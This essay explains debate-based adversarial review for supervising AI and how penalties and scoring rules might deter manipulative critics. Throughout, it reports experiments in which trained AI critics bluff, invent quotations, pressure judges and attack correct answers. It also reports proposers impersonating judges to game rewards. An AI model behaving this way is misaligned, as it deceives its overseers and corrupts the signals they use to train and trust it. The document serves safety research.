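# How adversarial review can resist manipulative critics: ties, abstention and asymmetric payoffs

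## Proposers, critics and judges: how adversarial review works

Adversarial review checks an answer by giving someone a reason to attack it. A proposer puts forward an answer, a critic may object to it, and a judge rules on the dispute. Court trials work somewhat like this, as do the bounties that software companies pay outsiders for finding faults in their code. Since 2018, AI safety researchers have studied adversarial review as a way to supervise AI systems whose work their supervisors cannot check unaided. In that research, the proposer and the critic are usually language models, and the judge is a person or a weaker model. The judge's rulings also serve as rewards during training, so the proposer learns to write answers that the judge accepts, and the critic learns to write objections that the judge upholds.

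Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) reproduce one such dispute in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. The problem asks for every x that makes log₂x, 1 + log₄x and log₈4x consecutive terms of a geometric sequence. The proposer wrote y for log₂x, reduced the condition to y² − 4y − 12 = 0, and correctly answered x = 64 or x = 1/4. The critic, a copy of the same model, claimed there was a "single, outcome-changing error". It said the proposer had relied on a rule that holds only when the first term is not zero, and had then mishandled the case where it is. But the first term is zero only at x = 1, where the sequence is 0, 1, 2/3 and is not geometric, so the objection could not change the answer. The judge, a smaller model, checked the algebra and rejected the objection.

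That judge was well placed to do so because it solves about two thirds of such problems by itself. A judge that cannot solve the problem has to rely on algebra it only partly follows and a confident claim that the algebra contains a fatal mistake. Kenton and colleagues approximated this weaker judge by switching off the model's step-by-step reasoning and keeping its written rulings under fifty words, and critics swayed it easily.

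### Why add a critic at all

Even without a critic, the judge faces persuasion from the proposer. In another of the records, a proposer trained without an opponent answered the following problem. A boss drops nine letters on a secretary's pile during the day, in numerical order, and the secretary always types the top one. Letter 8 is done by lunch. In how many orders might the secretary type the remaining letters after lunch? The proposer answered 128, stressing how easy and certain the derivation was, and the judge agreed. The correct answer is 704. The proposer had wrongly assumed that letter 9 always comes first after lunch.

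The judge would have to redo the count to find that mistake unaided, but can check it with a single example once somebody has pointed it out. Suppose the secretary comes back and types letter 7, then the boss brings letter 9 and the secretary types that. The order 7, 9 is therefore possible, and the proposer's 128 leaves it out. An example like this is a witness, a specific piece of evidence for a flaw that a judge can check without assessing the whole answer. The case for critics depends heavily on how often witnesses are easy to check but hard to find.

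*Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence that a critic helps in this way. The study used ten programming questions and chose the proposer's answers, from up to twenty attempts, by how well they did with the judge. As this selection became stricter, the proposer won more often but was right less often. When a critic's turn was added, the win rate fell and accuracy rose. Ten questions is a very small test, but the results match what the argument implies.

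### The 2018 debate proposal

Irving, Christiano and Amodei, researchers at OpenAI, brought the idea into AI safety with *AI safety via debate* (2018). They began with what a human supervisor can do with a task. A person can demonstrate some tasks, and can recognise good performance in others that they cannot do themselves, such as a robot's backflip. It is harder to supervise answers whose flaws are too subtle for the person to notice, so the supervisor needs a second system to point them out. That system's criticism may be wrong, and so may the reply to it, so Irving and colleagues let the exchange continue until it reaches something the person can judge.

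In their game, two agents see a question and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information, and that agent wins while the other loses. Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. One agent says Alaska and the other says Bali. The first replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The agents pursue the single line of argument that decides the choice, instead of listing every argument for every destination, and an agent that abandons its line loses.

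A mathematical version shows why this might defeat a false objection as well as a false answer. The proposer states how many primes lie below a billion and how many of those lie in the lower half of that range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and the critic says which. The proposer then splits that half, the critic picks again, and after about thirty halvings they are disputing a single number. The judge has to add, subtract and test one number for primality. The critic cannot win against a true count, because every path of objections ends at a number the proposer is right about.

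Irving and colleagues state the general result in terms of complexity theory. Let H be a judge that can run only fast (polynomial-time) computations. If the judge checks one submitted proof x for a question q, the system can settle questions of the form "there exists an x such that H(q, x) accepts", which make up the class NP. With alternating turns, the form becomes "there exists an x₀ such that for all x₁ there exists an x₂ …", where the proposer chooses x₀, x₂ and so on, and the critic chooses the rest. If both players always make the best move, polynomially many turns are enough to cover all of PSPACE, the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. However, the honest side may need an enormous amount of computation. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) later addressed this in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* with protocols in which the honest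 side needs only polynomially many steps, even if the dishonest side can use exponentially many.

For people and language models, whether such a game works depends on an empirical claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, two agents playing as well as possible would both tell the truth. The 2018 test of this claim was modest. Two programs saw a handwritten digit, and one argued for the true digit while the other argued for a false one. They took turns revealing pixels to a judge that could see nothing else. The judge named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time from six random pixels and 88.9% of the time from six pixels chosen by the debaters. For the 88.9% figure, the liar had to name a false digit in advance. When it didn't have to, the honest side won only 74.4% of games. Neither program could fake a pixel, but a critic writing in English can fake nearly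 anything, so the experiment is weak evidence about the disputes that matter here.

Irving and colleagues acknowledged that people tend to believe arguments for what they already think, and that training a system to be as convincing as possible sounds a lot like training it to deceive. They considered softening the contest by rewarding both agents whenever both seemed honest. But without an independent definition of honesty, the agents could settle on lies that sounded consistent. The agents therefore had to remain opponents, which left the critic with an interest in winning.

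Experiments before 2025 mostly used debaters who had not been trained for the game, and the results were mixed. Several used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recount in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that Parrish and colleagues tried one and two turns of human debate in 2022 and found no significant gain in judges' accuracy. In their own experiment, Michael and colleagues let the judge take part in the exchange and dropped the 2018 rule that a debater caught lying loses automatically. They found that debate helped when the debaters were skilled humans, but not when they were GPT-4. In 2024 Khan and colleagues reported gains with language models on texts hidden from the judge. Kenton and colleagues found smaller and less consistent gains where the judge could see the material. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward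 Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) take this contrast to suggest that debaters had partly been fetching evidence for the judge, rather than helping the judge check an argument. The main study that did train its debaters was *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024), which found that practice at debating raised judge accuracy by four percentage points, while practice at one-sided persuasion brought no such gain.

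### Two ways for a judge to be wrong

A judge can accept a wrong answer or reject a right one. Critics exist to prevent the first error, which is what happened in the secretary puzzle. Elasky and colleagues tested untrained critics that could agree or disagree with the proposer. In three of five pairings of models, the critic cut wrong acceptances by 7 to 10 percentage points compared with a proposer arguing alone, while wrong rejections stayed about the same. In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference to the judge's overall performance.

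Elasky and colleagues regard accepting a wrong answer as the worse error in training, because it teaches a model that flawed reasoning is rewarded, whereas rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. That seems right while such rejections are rare. But the proposer's incentive to answer correctly depends on the gap between the judge's acceptance rates for right and wrong answers. Suppose a judge alone accepts 90% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, a gap of 40 points. An honest critic lowers the second figure to 20%, which widens the gap to 70 points. A critic that can talk the judge out of almost anything lowers the figures to 30% and 20%, a gap of only 10 points, so the proposer gains little by being right.

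A manipulative critic wins when the judge rejects an answer. If the answer is wrong, a dishonest objection still produces the correct verdict, though for a bad reason. The damage occurs when the judge rejects a correct answer. In *RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) saw this happen more and more as reinforcement learning strengthened their critics.

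In a blog post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that the critic, like a highly motivated defence attorney, can lie without the procedure having failed, because users get only the proposer's first answer once training is over. This is a fair point about the goal, but the critic still needs limits. In preliminary runs with no cap on the length of objections, their critics exploited the judge and the proposer's accuracy collapsed.

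### How to win without a flaw

A spurious critique alleges a material flaw where there is none. A critic can get one past a judge by applying pressure. Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe critics that wrote in bold and capitals and demanded a ruling against the proposer because of a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". The critics that Wells and colleagues trained repeatedly declared, in strong emotive language, that a solution fell short of a proof. Such language adds no evidence, and a judge who can check the work can ignore it, but one who can't may take the force of the complaint as a sign of how bad the mistake is.

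Invented details work differently because they look like evidence. Facing the weakened judge, critics in the study by Kenton and colleagues made up quotations from the proposer's solution and falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem. In principle, a judge can easily test either claim, for example by looking for the quoted words in the solution. The tactic works when the judge does not make the effort to check.

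The critic's remaining option is to avoid any claim specific enough to be wrong. In one dispute the proposer had solved a pair of equations correctly, and the critic asked the judge to "carefully examine" a derivative and the conclusions drawn from it. The critic identified no error, and there was none. The proposer replied that the derivative was standard and correct, and even the weakened judge found for the proposer. Still, such a request can leave suspicion behind, and it contains no false statement for the proposer to refute. One prompt in the study instructed critics to do this. If they could find no error, they were to direct the judge to the part most in need of attention and not call the solution correct, since they might have missed a real mistake. Vagueness is awkward to punish because an honest critic can also find no error and be unsure whether one exists.

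The 2018 proposal gives a partial answer in a thought experiment about a proof thousands of pages long. The critic has to claim that Lemma 23.8 on page 1729 is the *first* mistake, and so cannot retreat to an earlier step if the lemma turns out to be sound. The argument narrows to one inference that the judge may be able to check without understanding all its terms. Irving and colleagues expected readers to find this uncomfortable, and asked whether real people could judge such a dispute well.

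### Outcomes and payoffs

When the critic raises an objection, the judge may uphold or reject it. The critic may also abstain, raising no objection. Some rules allow a tie, in which the judge finds for neither side because the judge cannot resolve the dispute. Each outcome has a payoff for the proposer and the critic, and these payoffs determine which tactics are worth learning.

In the scheme Kenton and colleagues used, the judge votes eight times. The proposer receives the share r of votes in its favour and the critic receives 1 − r, so six votes out of eight give 0.75 to the proposer and 0.25 to the critic. The game is constant-sum, so whatever one side gains, the other loses. The critic gets no separate payoff for staying silent. Suppose the judge, left alone, would cast one vote in eight against a correct answer. A critic that confirms the answer then earns 0.125. A critic that invents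 an objection earns more if it turns even one more vote against the answer, and still earns 0.125 if it turns none. Early in training the critics often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end they rarely did, even when prompted to confirm correct solutions.

Asymmetric payoffs change this calculation by making the penalty for a failed objection larger or smaller than the reward for a successful one. Wells and colleagues suggest a large penalty whenever the proposer can show that a critique was spurious. But payoffs have to depend on the judge's rulings, because nobody has the right answer to check those rulings against in the cases that need adversarial review. A penalty for rejected objections deters a critic who expects the judge to rule against it, but does little to deter one who expects to win by pressuring the judge. It may also silence an honest critic whose objection is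 true but hard to follow.

Under fixed stakes, a debater who is losing may also look for a subtle true argument or gamble on a lie. Irving and colleagues compare this to a losing Go player who starts a large fight because only winning counts, whatever the margin. They suggested letting the judge award a graded score between −1 and 1, which would discourage gambles that lower the expected score, though it makes the judge's task harder.

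For questions that nobody can settle within the debate, they wanted the judge to reward an agent for admitting ignorance, provided it could also defend that ignorance as justified. Without that condition, an agent would win every debate by claiming that nobody can know. Ties raise a similar problem, because an unresolved dispute has to count against one side. If ties favour the critic, it may be able to win with a vague objection, and if they favour the proposer, it may be able to win with an answer too tangled to attack.

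## What trained critics do to weaker judges

A critic that earns whatever the proposer loses has an incentive to attack correct answers, but a model may not learn to do so. Two groups tested this in 2026 by training critics against a weaker judge with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned it a reward. In both experiments, the critics learned to exploit the judge. The proposers kept improving, so researchers disagree about how much the critics' behaviour matters.

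### Harsh critics and a small judge

Wells and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, to play both proposer and critic in debates over problems from the two hardest levels of MATH, a standard collection of competition questions. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model from Meta, acted as judge and received no training. In the short version, the proposer gave a solution, the critic attacked it and the judge ruled. The long version added a rebuttal from the proposer and a closing statement from the critic. Each training step used 512 debates, eight on each of 64 problems, and a run of 100 steps cost about $250.

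Two further runs had no critic. One rewarded the proposer for convincing the judge, and the other rewarded it for matching the known correct answer. Wells and colleagues expected the first to be a floor for debate and the second a ceiling. The results with the Llama judge roughly matched this expectation. The proposer's accuracy rose in every run, and the two debate versions finished between the two runs without a critic.

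The judge did much worse. In the long game, the share of solutions it ruled on correctly fell sharply after about fifty steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct ones. When Wells and colleagues read the transcripts, they found that the critic had learned to condemn every solution in the same severe terms, whether or not it contained a mistake. In the long game, the critic had also learned to agree in its first turn that the solution appeared correct, then denounce it in the closing statement. The proposer had already used its rebuttal to reply to a critic that agreed with it, so it had no turn left to answer the attack.

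Wells and colleagues repeated the runs with a better judge, Qwen3-30B-A3B itself, which at the start could tell right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly. It too began to reject more correct solutions as training went on, although the rise was more gradual and less extreme. This is arguably the more worrying result, because being able to check the work did not fully protect the judge.

Wells and colleagues blame two features of the game. The critic always gains when the judge rejects a solution and earns nothing for honesty, and the critic speaks last in both versions. They suggest fixing the first with the large penalty for spurious critiques mentioned earlier, and the second with closing statements that both sides submit at the same time. They had tried neither, and they worry that they could end up patching one failure after another. Simultaneous closings would stop the critic from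 replying to the rebuttal, but a critic that had pretended to agree could still reverse itself in its closing, and the proposer would have to write its own without knowing about the reversal.

The accuracy gains are tentative. The published curves come from a single random seed, and Wells and colleagues spent more effort on the prompts for debate than on those for the run without a critic. They also did not include a comparison with an untrained critic. The evidence for the spurious critiques is stronger, because they appeared with both judges.

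### How accuracy can rise while verdicts get worse

A proposer can learn mathematics from a judge that rejects most correct solutions because training compares the proposer's attempts with one another. The proposer makes eight attempts at each problem, and the method rewards each attempt by how far it beats the average of the eight. If the critic makes the judge equally harsh on all eight, the average falls too and the effect cancels out.

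Suppose four of the eight attempts are right, and under the critic's influence the judge accepts 20% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones. The average reward is then 0.125. Right attempts average 0.075 above this and wrong ones 0.075 below, so the proposer still learns to produce right solutions, but the training signal is weak. If the judge gives one yes-or-no verdict per attempt, it will reject all eight about a third of the time, and the proposer will learn nothing from those attempts.

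A critic can therefore corrupt many verdicts before it makes those two acceptance rates equal and leaves the proposer with nothing to learn from.

### Debate with a word limit

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind think Wells and colleagues picked problems that were too easy. Qwen had nearly mastered MATH before training, which they think led Wells and colleagues to handicap it by limiting each turn to 768 tokens (words or parts of words). Kenton and colleagues used harder problems, similar to those on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class in both roles, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The trained model was slightly worse than the judge at these problems at first but soon overtook it. In either role, it could reason privately at length before writing the text the judge would see.

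The payoffs were constant-sum, with each side earning its share of the judge's votes. As partial protection, the judge was instructed to ignore persuasive language and warned that the critic would look for flaws even in correct solutions.

Without a critic, the proposer soon learned to cheat by adding approving remarks to its solutions in the names of the judge and an imaginary critic. Its wrong answer to the secretary puzzle, for instance, included a critic who confirmed each step and found no flaws. After 30% of training, about 90% of solutions contained such impersonations, and by 60% almost all did. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The proposer's reward kept rising as its accuracy fell.

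With a critic in the game, these impersonations did not take hold, and the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Kenton and colleagues measured reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is

(TP·TN − FP·FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

Here TP counts right answers that the judge accepted, TN wrong answers it rejected, FP wrong answers it accepted and FN right answers it rejected. A perfect judge scores 1 and a judge that guesses scores about 0. The measure is useful because it falls when the proposer persuades the judge to accept wrong answers and also when the critic persuades it to reject right ones. Simple accuracy can hide these failures. If three quarters of the answers are right, a judge that accepts everything will be right three quarters of the time, even though its verdicts do nothing to separate right answers from wrong ones.

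On problems held back from training, the proposer's accuracy peaked at 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one, and 77.3% when trained on the true answers. The critic therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's rewards and training on perfect ones (2.1 of 4.7 points). Kenton and colleagues care more about what happened after the peak, when accuracy declined without a critic but held up with one. Without the right answers, developers can't tell when to stop training, so it helps a lot if further training does no harm.

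The two-point gain is based on three runs without a critic, four with one and a single run on true answers. Debate's estimated chance of having the higher peak is 99.9%, but Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this overstates the certainty because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. They also trained the debaters at a quarter of the usual learning rate, and only half of each batch went to the proposer's solutions. Slower learning may therefore explain some of the delay in the judge's decline, though it would less obviously explain the higher peak.

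These results all depended on keeping the critic's objections short. The early runs without a limit collapsed because the judge tended to favour whoever wrote more, so the critic wrote longer and longer objections until it won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues then tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, and reduced the critic's reward in proportion to any excess. All three limits gave similar peaks. At 150 words the critic started using bold type and emphatic language and sometimes dominated the game, but the proposer's accuracy stayed stable.

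Even under the limits, the critic was not always candid. It pointed out some steps that the proposer had skipped, but it also quibbled over the wording of the problem, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex. The quibbles rarely won a majority of the judge's votes, but even one extra vote raised the critic's reward.

In their default prompt, Kenton and colleagues called the critic an "Honest Broker" whose first duty was to the truth. They told it to confirm a correct solution and said that misleading the judge would be a direct failure of its role. In a second prompt, they asked for the strongest possible case against the proposer. By the end of training, the critic behaved the same way under both. Both prompts included an instruction to find "the single, outcome-changing error" if the proposer was wrong, and in the geometric-sequence dispute the critic repeated that phrase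 to describe an error that didn't exist.

### What fits in a hundred words

How much a word limit hurts a critic depends on how many words a true objection needs. In one published dispute, a critic refuted a wrong answer in less than a hundred words. The problem was to find the smallest possible product of two sums of ratios, where the two sums add up to 8. The proposer turned this into a question about a cubic equation that must have three positive roots. It found the point at which the curve first becomes able to turn, assumed that three roots were possible there, and arrived at about 15.86. The critic correctly replied that the equation has only one real root at this point, so the proposer's minimum could not occur. The true minimum is 22√11 − 57, or about 15.97.

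The judge tried several times to find the minimum itself and failed, but it could still confirm that the proposer's value was impossible, so it ruled for the critic. Adversarial review is meant to work this way, and fifty more words would have added little.

Some flaws are harder to explain briefly, such as an assumption that shifts slightly between pages of an argument, or a summary that misleads by leaving out parts of a long document. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their word limits stop a critic from explaining subtle errors clearly, even where a longer explanation might have helped the judge. The similar peaks at 50, 100 and 150 words suggest that this loss was small for competition problems. But it could be much larger for other tasks on which they hope to use debate, such as open-ended research and long records of an AI agent's work. They consider finding a less restrictive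 way to balance the game an unsolved problem.

### A weaker judge, and a chance to reply

With the weakened judge, which could not reason step by step, the critic mostly stopped engaging with the mathematics and relied on bluffs, including the invented quotations described earlier. Nearly all of its valid objections were about the proposer's copying errors. The weakened judge's reliability fell faster than the standard judge's had.

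Kenton and colleagues then gave the proposer a rebuttal after the critic's turn. This kept the weakened judge more reliable and raised the proposer's accuracy nearly to the level achieved with the standard judge and no rebuttal. Early tests found no benefit from the extra turn for the standard judge. The rebuttal may help the weakened judge because the proposer knows what it wrote and can expose a made-up quotation that this judge would not check. The proposer also took up bold type, capitals and accusations against the critic, but the judge's behaviour improved, as it went back to examining mathematical details.

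In Wells and colleagues' long game, the proposer also had a rebuttal, but the critic spoke after it and the judge became much worse. The contrast fits their suspicion about the last word, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to settle it. Judges also differ in how they use a critic's arguments, and Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped only when the judge treated the critic's position as a claim to verify.

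Kenton and colleagues also tested whether the critic would do better if it were rewarded for the truth. They froze the proposer and trained only the critic, using the known answers. The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for leading the judge to the correct verdict. It could recognise errors but had difficulty convincing the judge of them. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge's verdicts were too noisy for the critic to learn from, or that the judge rarely changed its verdict once it had reached one.

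Learning to persuade the judge also carried over to new problems more easily than learning mathematics did. When models were trained on a fifth of the usual problems, the one that learned from true answers lost more of its advantage on unseen problems than the one that learned from the judge. This is probably because the judge has the same weaknesses on every question, while each kind of problem needs its own mathematics. The models in this comparison were proposers, but by the same reasoning a critic would have reason to bluff, because it would need to discover the trick only once.

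All of these judges were language models, and people might react differently. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 human judgments on unfamiliar questions about science and technology. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite answers, in three turns each of at most 100 words. People chose the true answer 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though the fall was not statistically significant. The human result is encouraging, but people were still wrong on more than two questions in five after reading a debate. The debaters had also never trained against them, and Kenton and Wells had seen the worst behaviour emerge only with training.

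### Whether the critic needs training

If an untrained critic helped just as much, developers could avoid creating a manipulative one. Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment studied this without training any models. They applied the best-of-n selection described earlier to the critic's objections as well as the proposer's answers. Selection is an easier substitute for training because both make winning moves more common.

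For each question, they collected 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. That took about 52,500 calls to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and cost around $500 per question. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, then gave the probability that each solution was correct. If N solutions are ranked from worst to best, and one draws n of them at random with replacement and keeps the best, the solution in position k is chosen with probability

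(k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ.

With 50 solutions, the top one has a 2% chance of selection when n is 1 and an 18% chance when n is 10. Reversing the ranking in the same formula favours the critiques that hurt a solution most. Gould and colleagues could therefore strengthen the proposer and the critic separately and see which mattered.

Adding a critic also helped with proofs in the formal language Lean, as it did with the programming questions described earlier. Choosing the critic's most damaging objections made almost no further difference, though with only 28 questions, the main experiment could not rule out a small benefit from a stronger critic. Selection did help on five of the ten programming questions, because stronger critiques were better at working out numerical counterexamples. Rebuttals helped with programming and with the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 but hurt with Lean.

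In one of these counterexamples, the proposer's program was supposed to calculate the average number of random moves needed to visit every point in a star-shaped network. A weak critique gave the true average for two points joined to a centre as 6, which matched the program's output. The judge put the proposer's chance of being right at 59%. A stronger critique gave the true average for the same case as 4 and presented the mismatch as proof that the program was wrong. The judge's estimate fell to zero. The program was indeed wrong, but the true average is 5, because it takes one move to reach the first point and an average of four more to reach the other. The stronger critique used the right test but got the arithmetic wrong. The judge answered in a single word, with no reasoning, and could hardly have noticed the error.

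In a follow-up comment on the study, one of the researchers separated the effect of averaging extra critiques, which gives a steadier estimate of how well a solution stands up, from the effect of picking out the harshest. Averaging had a large effect, while picking the harshest had little effect except on programming questions with rebuttals. During training, the judge might see only one critique of each solution, and would then get no benefit from averaging fifty.

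Other evidence favours training the critic. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, fixed critics did no better than having no critic, and sometimes did worse. *RLAC* (Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a writer and a critic together on factual text and code, and found that a critic that kept learning worked better than a fixed one. But in *RLAC* the critic proposes a likely error and an external check decides whether it is real, so the critic gains nothing by being persuasive.

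Best-of-n selection probably understates both what training can add and what can go wrong, because it only chooses among things a model would already write, one question at a time. Over thousands of attempts, a proposer in training can learn what a fixed critic overlooks, and a critic in training can develop a single style of bluff that works on every question. Arcadia Alignment warns that selection cannot reveal such universal tricks. A fixed critic may well be enough for light training, but the case for relying on one over a long training run is weak.

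### Whether it matters if the critic lies

The DeepMind team tolerates a dishonest critic because users get only the proposer's first answer. Kenton and colleagues add in their blog post that the critic's advantage makes the test conservative, because the proposer's solution has to be convincing enough to survive whatever the critic says against it.

Their best evidence comes from an experiment with a critic prompted to defend wrong solutions and invent fatal flaws in right ones. Throughout training, this critic kept making up arithmetic errors, and the weakened judge believed them. The proposer still reached about the same peak accuracy as in ordinary debate with that judge, but the ordinary critic was already bluffing most of the time. The experiment therefore shows that a critic told to lie does little more damage than one that has learned to, but it doesn't show how much better the proposer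 would have done against an honest critic.

The argument also holds only if nobody needs the verdicts for anything else. But developers might sometimes run a full debate after deployment to catch misbehaviour, as the same blog post suggests, and they would then be relying on the verdict. A critic that had learned to condemn everything would raise so many false alarms that genuine misbehaviour would be hard to find, and a judge that had learned to discount the critic might miss real problems.

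Manipulation is also hard to detect during training when the correct answers are unknown. Kenton and colleagues could tell that a 150-word critic was tolerable and an unlimited one was not because they had correct answers to measure accuracy against. Without those answers, they would see a critic winning more often but would have to guess whether it was finding more flaws or fooling the judge more often. They propose substituting a stronger model's judgments, which would help only where a stronger and reliable judge exists.

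Word limits are the clearest sign that the critic's dishonesty does harm. They were necessary because the critic misused its freedom to speak, but they also restrict a critic with something important to explain. The DeepMind team acknowledges that restricting the critic may suppress substantive objections and let subtle flaws through. Those flaws would end up in the proposer's answers, which are what we should care about according to the argument.

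Finally, in both experiments one model played both roles, so users receive a model that has also practised bluffing. The DeepMind team wants accurate rewards mainly because it worries that a model rewarded for cheating in one setting may become more willing to cheat in others. The same concern seems to apply to rewards for fabricating a quotation. Kenton and colleagues measured accuracy, rewards and the judge's reliability, none of which would show whether cheating had spread to other settings. Training the critic as a separate model would keep its habits out of the model that users receive, but would double the memory needed for training.

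## Scoring a critic who may stay silent

In both experiments the critic gained whatever the proposer lost, so it had little reason to stay silent about a correct answer. The obvious remedy is to let the critic abstain without penalty and penalize it for objections that fail. How well this works depends on the size of the penalty and, even more, on how often the judge upholds false objections.

### When an objection pays

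Suppose an objection earns the critic g if the judge upholds it and costs c if the judge rejects it, while abstaining pays 0. If the critic expects to win with probability q, attacking is worth

qg − (1 − q)c

on average, which is positive when q is greater than c/(g + c). With equal stakes, the critic should attack if it expects to win more than half the time. If a failure costs twice what a success earns, it should attack only when its chance is above two thirds.

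When c is zero, the threshold is also zero, so an attack is worthwhile whenever the judge might err. The critics that Kenton and colleagues trained were roughly in this position.

The chance of winning is different from the chance that the flaw is real. Let p be the critic's probability that the answer is flawed, and suppose the judge upholds true objections with probability a and false ones with probability b. The chance of winning is then pa + (1 − p)b, and the critic attacks when

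p > [c/(g + c) − b] / (a − b).

If g = 1, a = 0.9, b = 0.2 and c = 2, the critic attacks only if it is at least two-thirds sure of the flaw. If it learns to browbeat the judge and b rises to 0.7, a baseless objection wins 70% of the time. It needs to win only 67% of the time to break even, so the critic attacks every answer, including those it knows to be right. Raising c to 4 makes the critic attack only if it is at least 50% sure. But if the judge has not been manipulated and b is still 0.2, the same penalty silences every critic who is less than 86% sure.

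The table shows how confident a critic must be for attacking to be worthwhile, with g = 1. The last column is for an honest critic whose objection is hard to follow, so the judge upholds it only 60% of the time even when it is true.

| Cost of a failed objection | Sound judge (a = 0.9, b = 0.2) | Manipulated judge (a = 0.9, b = 0.7) | Flaw that is hard to explain (a = 0.6, b = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
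| 0 | always attacks | always attacks | always attacks |
| 1 | 43% | always attacks | 75% |
| 2 | 67% | always attacks | never attacks |
| 4 | 86% | 50% | never attacks |
| 9 | never attacks | never attacks | never attacks |

A penalty of 2 silences the critic who has a subtle but genuine objection, without stopping the critic who is bluffing. This is the main drawback of relying on penalties, because judges most need help with subtle flaws, and those are also the flaws a critic is least likely to convince them of.

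A penalty can separate true objections from false ones only if c/g lies between b/(1 − b) and a/(1 − a). Any value between 0.25 and 9 works for the sound judge, but the range shrinks to between 2.3 and 9 for the manipulated judge. If b reaches a, the range disappears, because a false objection then has the same chance of succeeding as a true one, and any penalty deters both or neither.

Whoever sets the penalty therefore needs to know a and b, and b changes as the critic learns. They can measure b only on answers they already know to be right or wrong, and the judge may do better on those than on the disputes where it needs a critic.

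### Chow's rule and confidence targets

C. K. Chow derived this threshold in 1970 for pattern-recognition systems that may decline to classify an input. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives a version in which a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −λ, and abstaining scores 0. A system should then answer when its chance of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ), which is the critic's rule with g = 1 and c = λ.

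Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, apply the same idea to the tests that developers use to compare models. Nine of the ten popular tests they reviewed mark answers simply as right or wrong and give nothing for "I don't know". A model taking such a test should always guess, just as a critic that loses nothing by failing should always attack. They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident and charging t/(1 − t) for a mistake. The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 50% and 9 for a threshold of 90%. (They give 2 as the penalty for 75%, but their formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 corresponds to two thirds.)

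*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a rescaled version in which a right answer gains 1 − t and a wrong one loses t. At a threshold of 85%, the model gains 0.15 or loses 0.85. Rescaling keeps the threshold the same but limits the loss from any mistake to at most 1.

Kalai and colleagues want the threshold written into each question, because whether a model should guess depends on the penalty for an error. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that training with one fixed penalty teaches a single trade-off, so the model usually has to be retrained if the consequences of errors change. This could matter a lot for a critic, since a false alarm about a rough draft does much less harm than one that delays a medical decision.

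A test-taker's answers usually go to a marker who has the right answers, whereas a critic's objection goes to a judge who may be wrong. Some ordinary tests blur this distinction because they use language models as markers, and Kalai and colleagues note that these may occasionally accept a bluff.

### Paying for an honest probability

A designer can ask the critic how likely the flaw is to be real and score the reply, instead of making the critic choose between attacking and abstaining. A scoring rule is proper if the critic gets its best average score by reporting what it believes. The Brier score is a common example. A critic that reports a probability of r receives 1 − (1 − r)² if the flaw is real and 1 − r² if it isn't.

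Suppose the critic believes there is a 70% chance of a flaw. Reporting 0.7 gives an average score of 0.7 × 0.91 + 0.3 × 0.51 = 0.79. Reporting 1 gives 0.70, and reporting 0.5 gives 0.75. The critic therefore scores lower on average if it overstates or understates its confidence, and it doesn't need to consider where anyone has set a threshold.

But if the score depends on the judge's ruling, the critic does best by predicting the ruling. A critic that knows an answer is right should report a 20% chance of a flaw to the sound judge above, and a 70% chance to the manipulated one. The score is still proper, but it now rewards an honest forecast of the judge's mistakes.

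*Surrogate Scoring Rules* (2018) shows how to correct for this when the judge's error rates are known. Let S₁ be the score the report would earn if the flaw were real, and S₀ the score if it were not. The designer pays

[(1 − b)S₁ − (1 − a)S₀] / (a − b)

when the judge upholds the objection, and

[aS₀ − bS₁] / (a − b)

when the judge rejects it. On average, the critic gets exactly what it would have got from someone who knew the truth. The price is noise, because both payments are divided by a − b. A critic that correctly reports no flaw receives either −0.14 or 1.29 from the sound judge, and either −0.5 or 4.5 from the manipulated one. The average is 1 in both cases, but the critic needs many more disputes to learn from the second. If b equals a, the formulas divide by zero.

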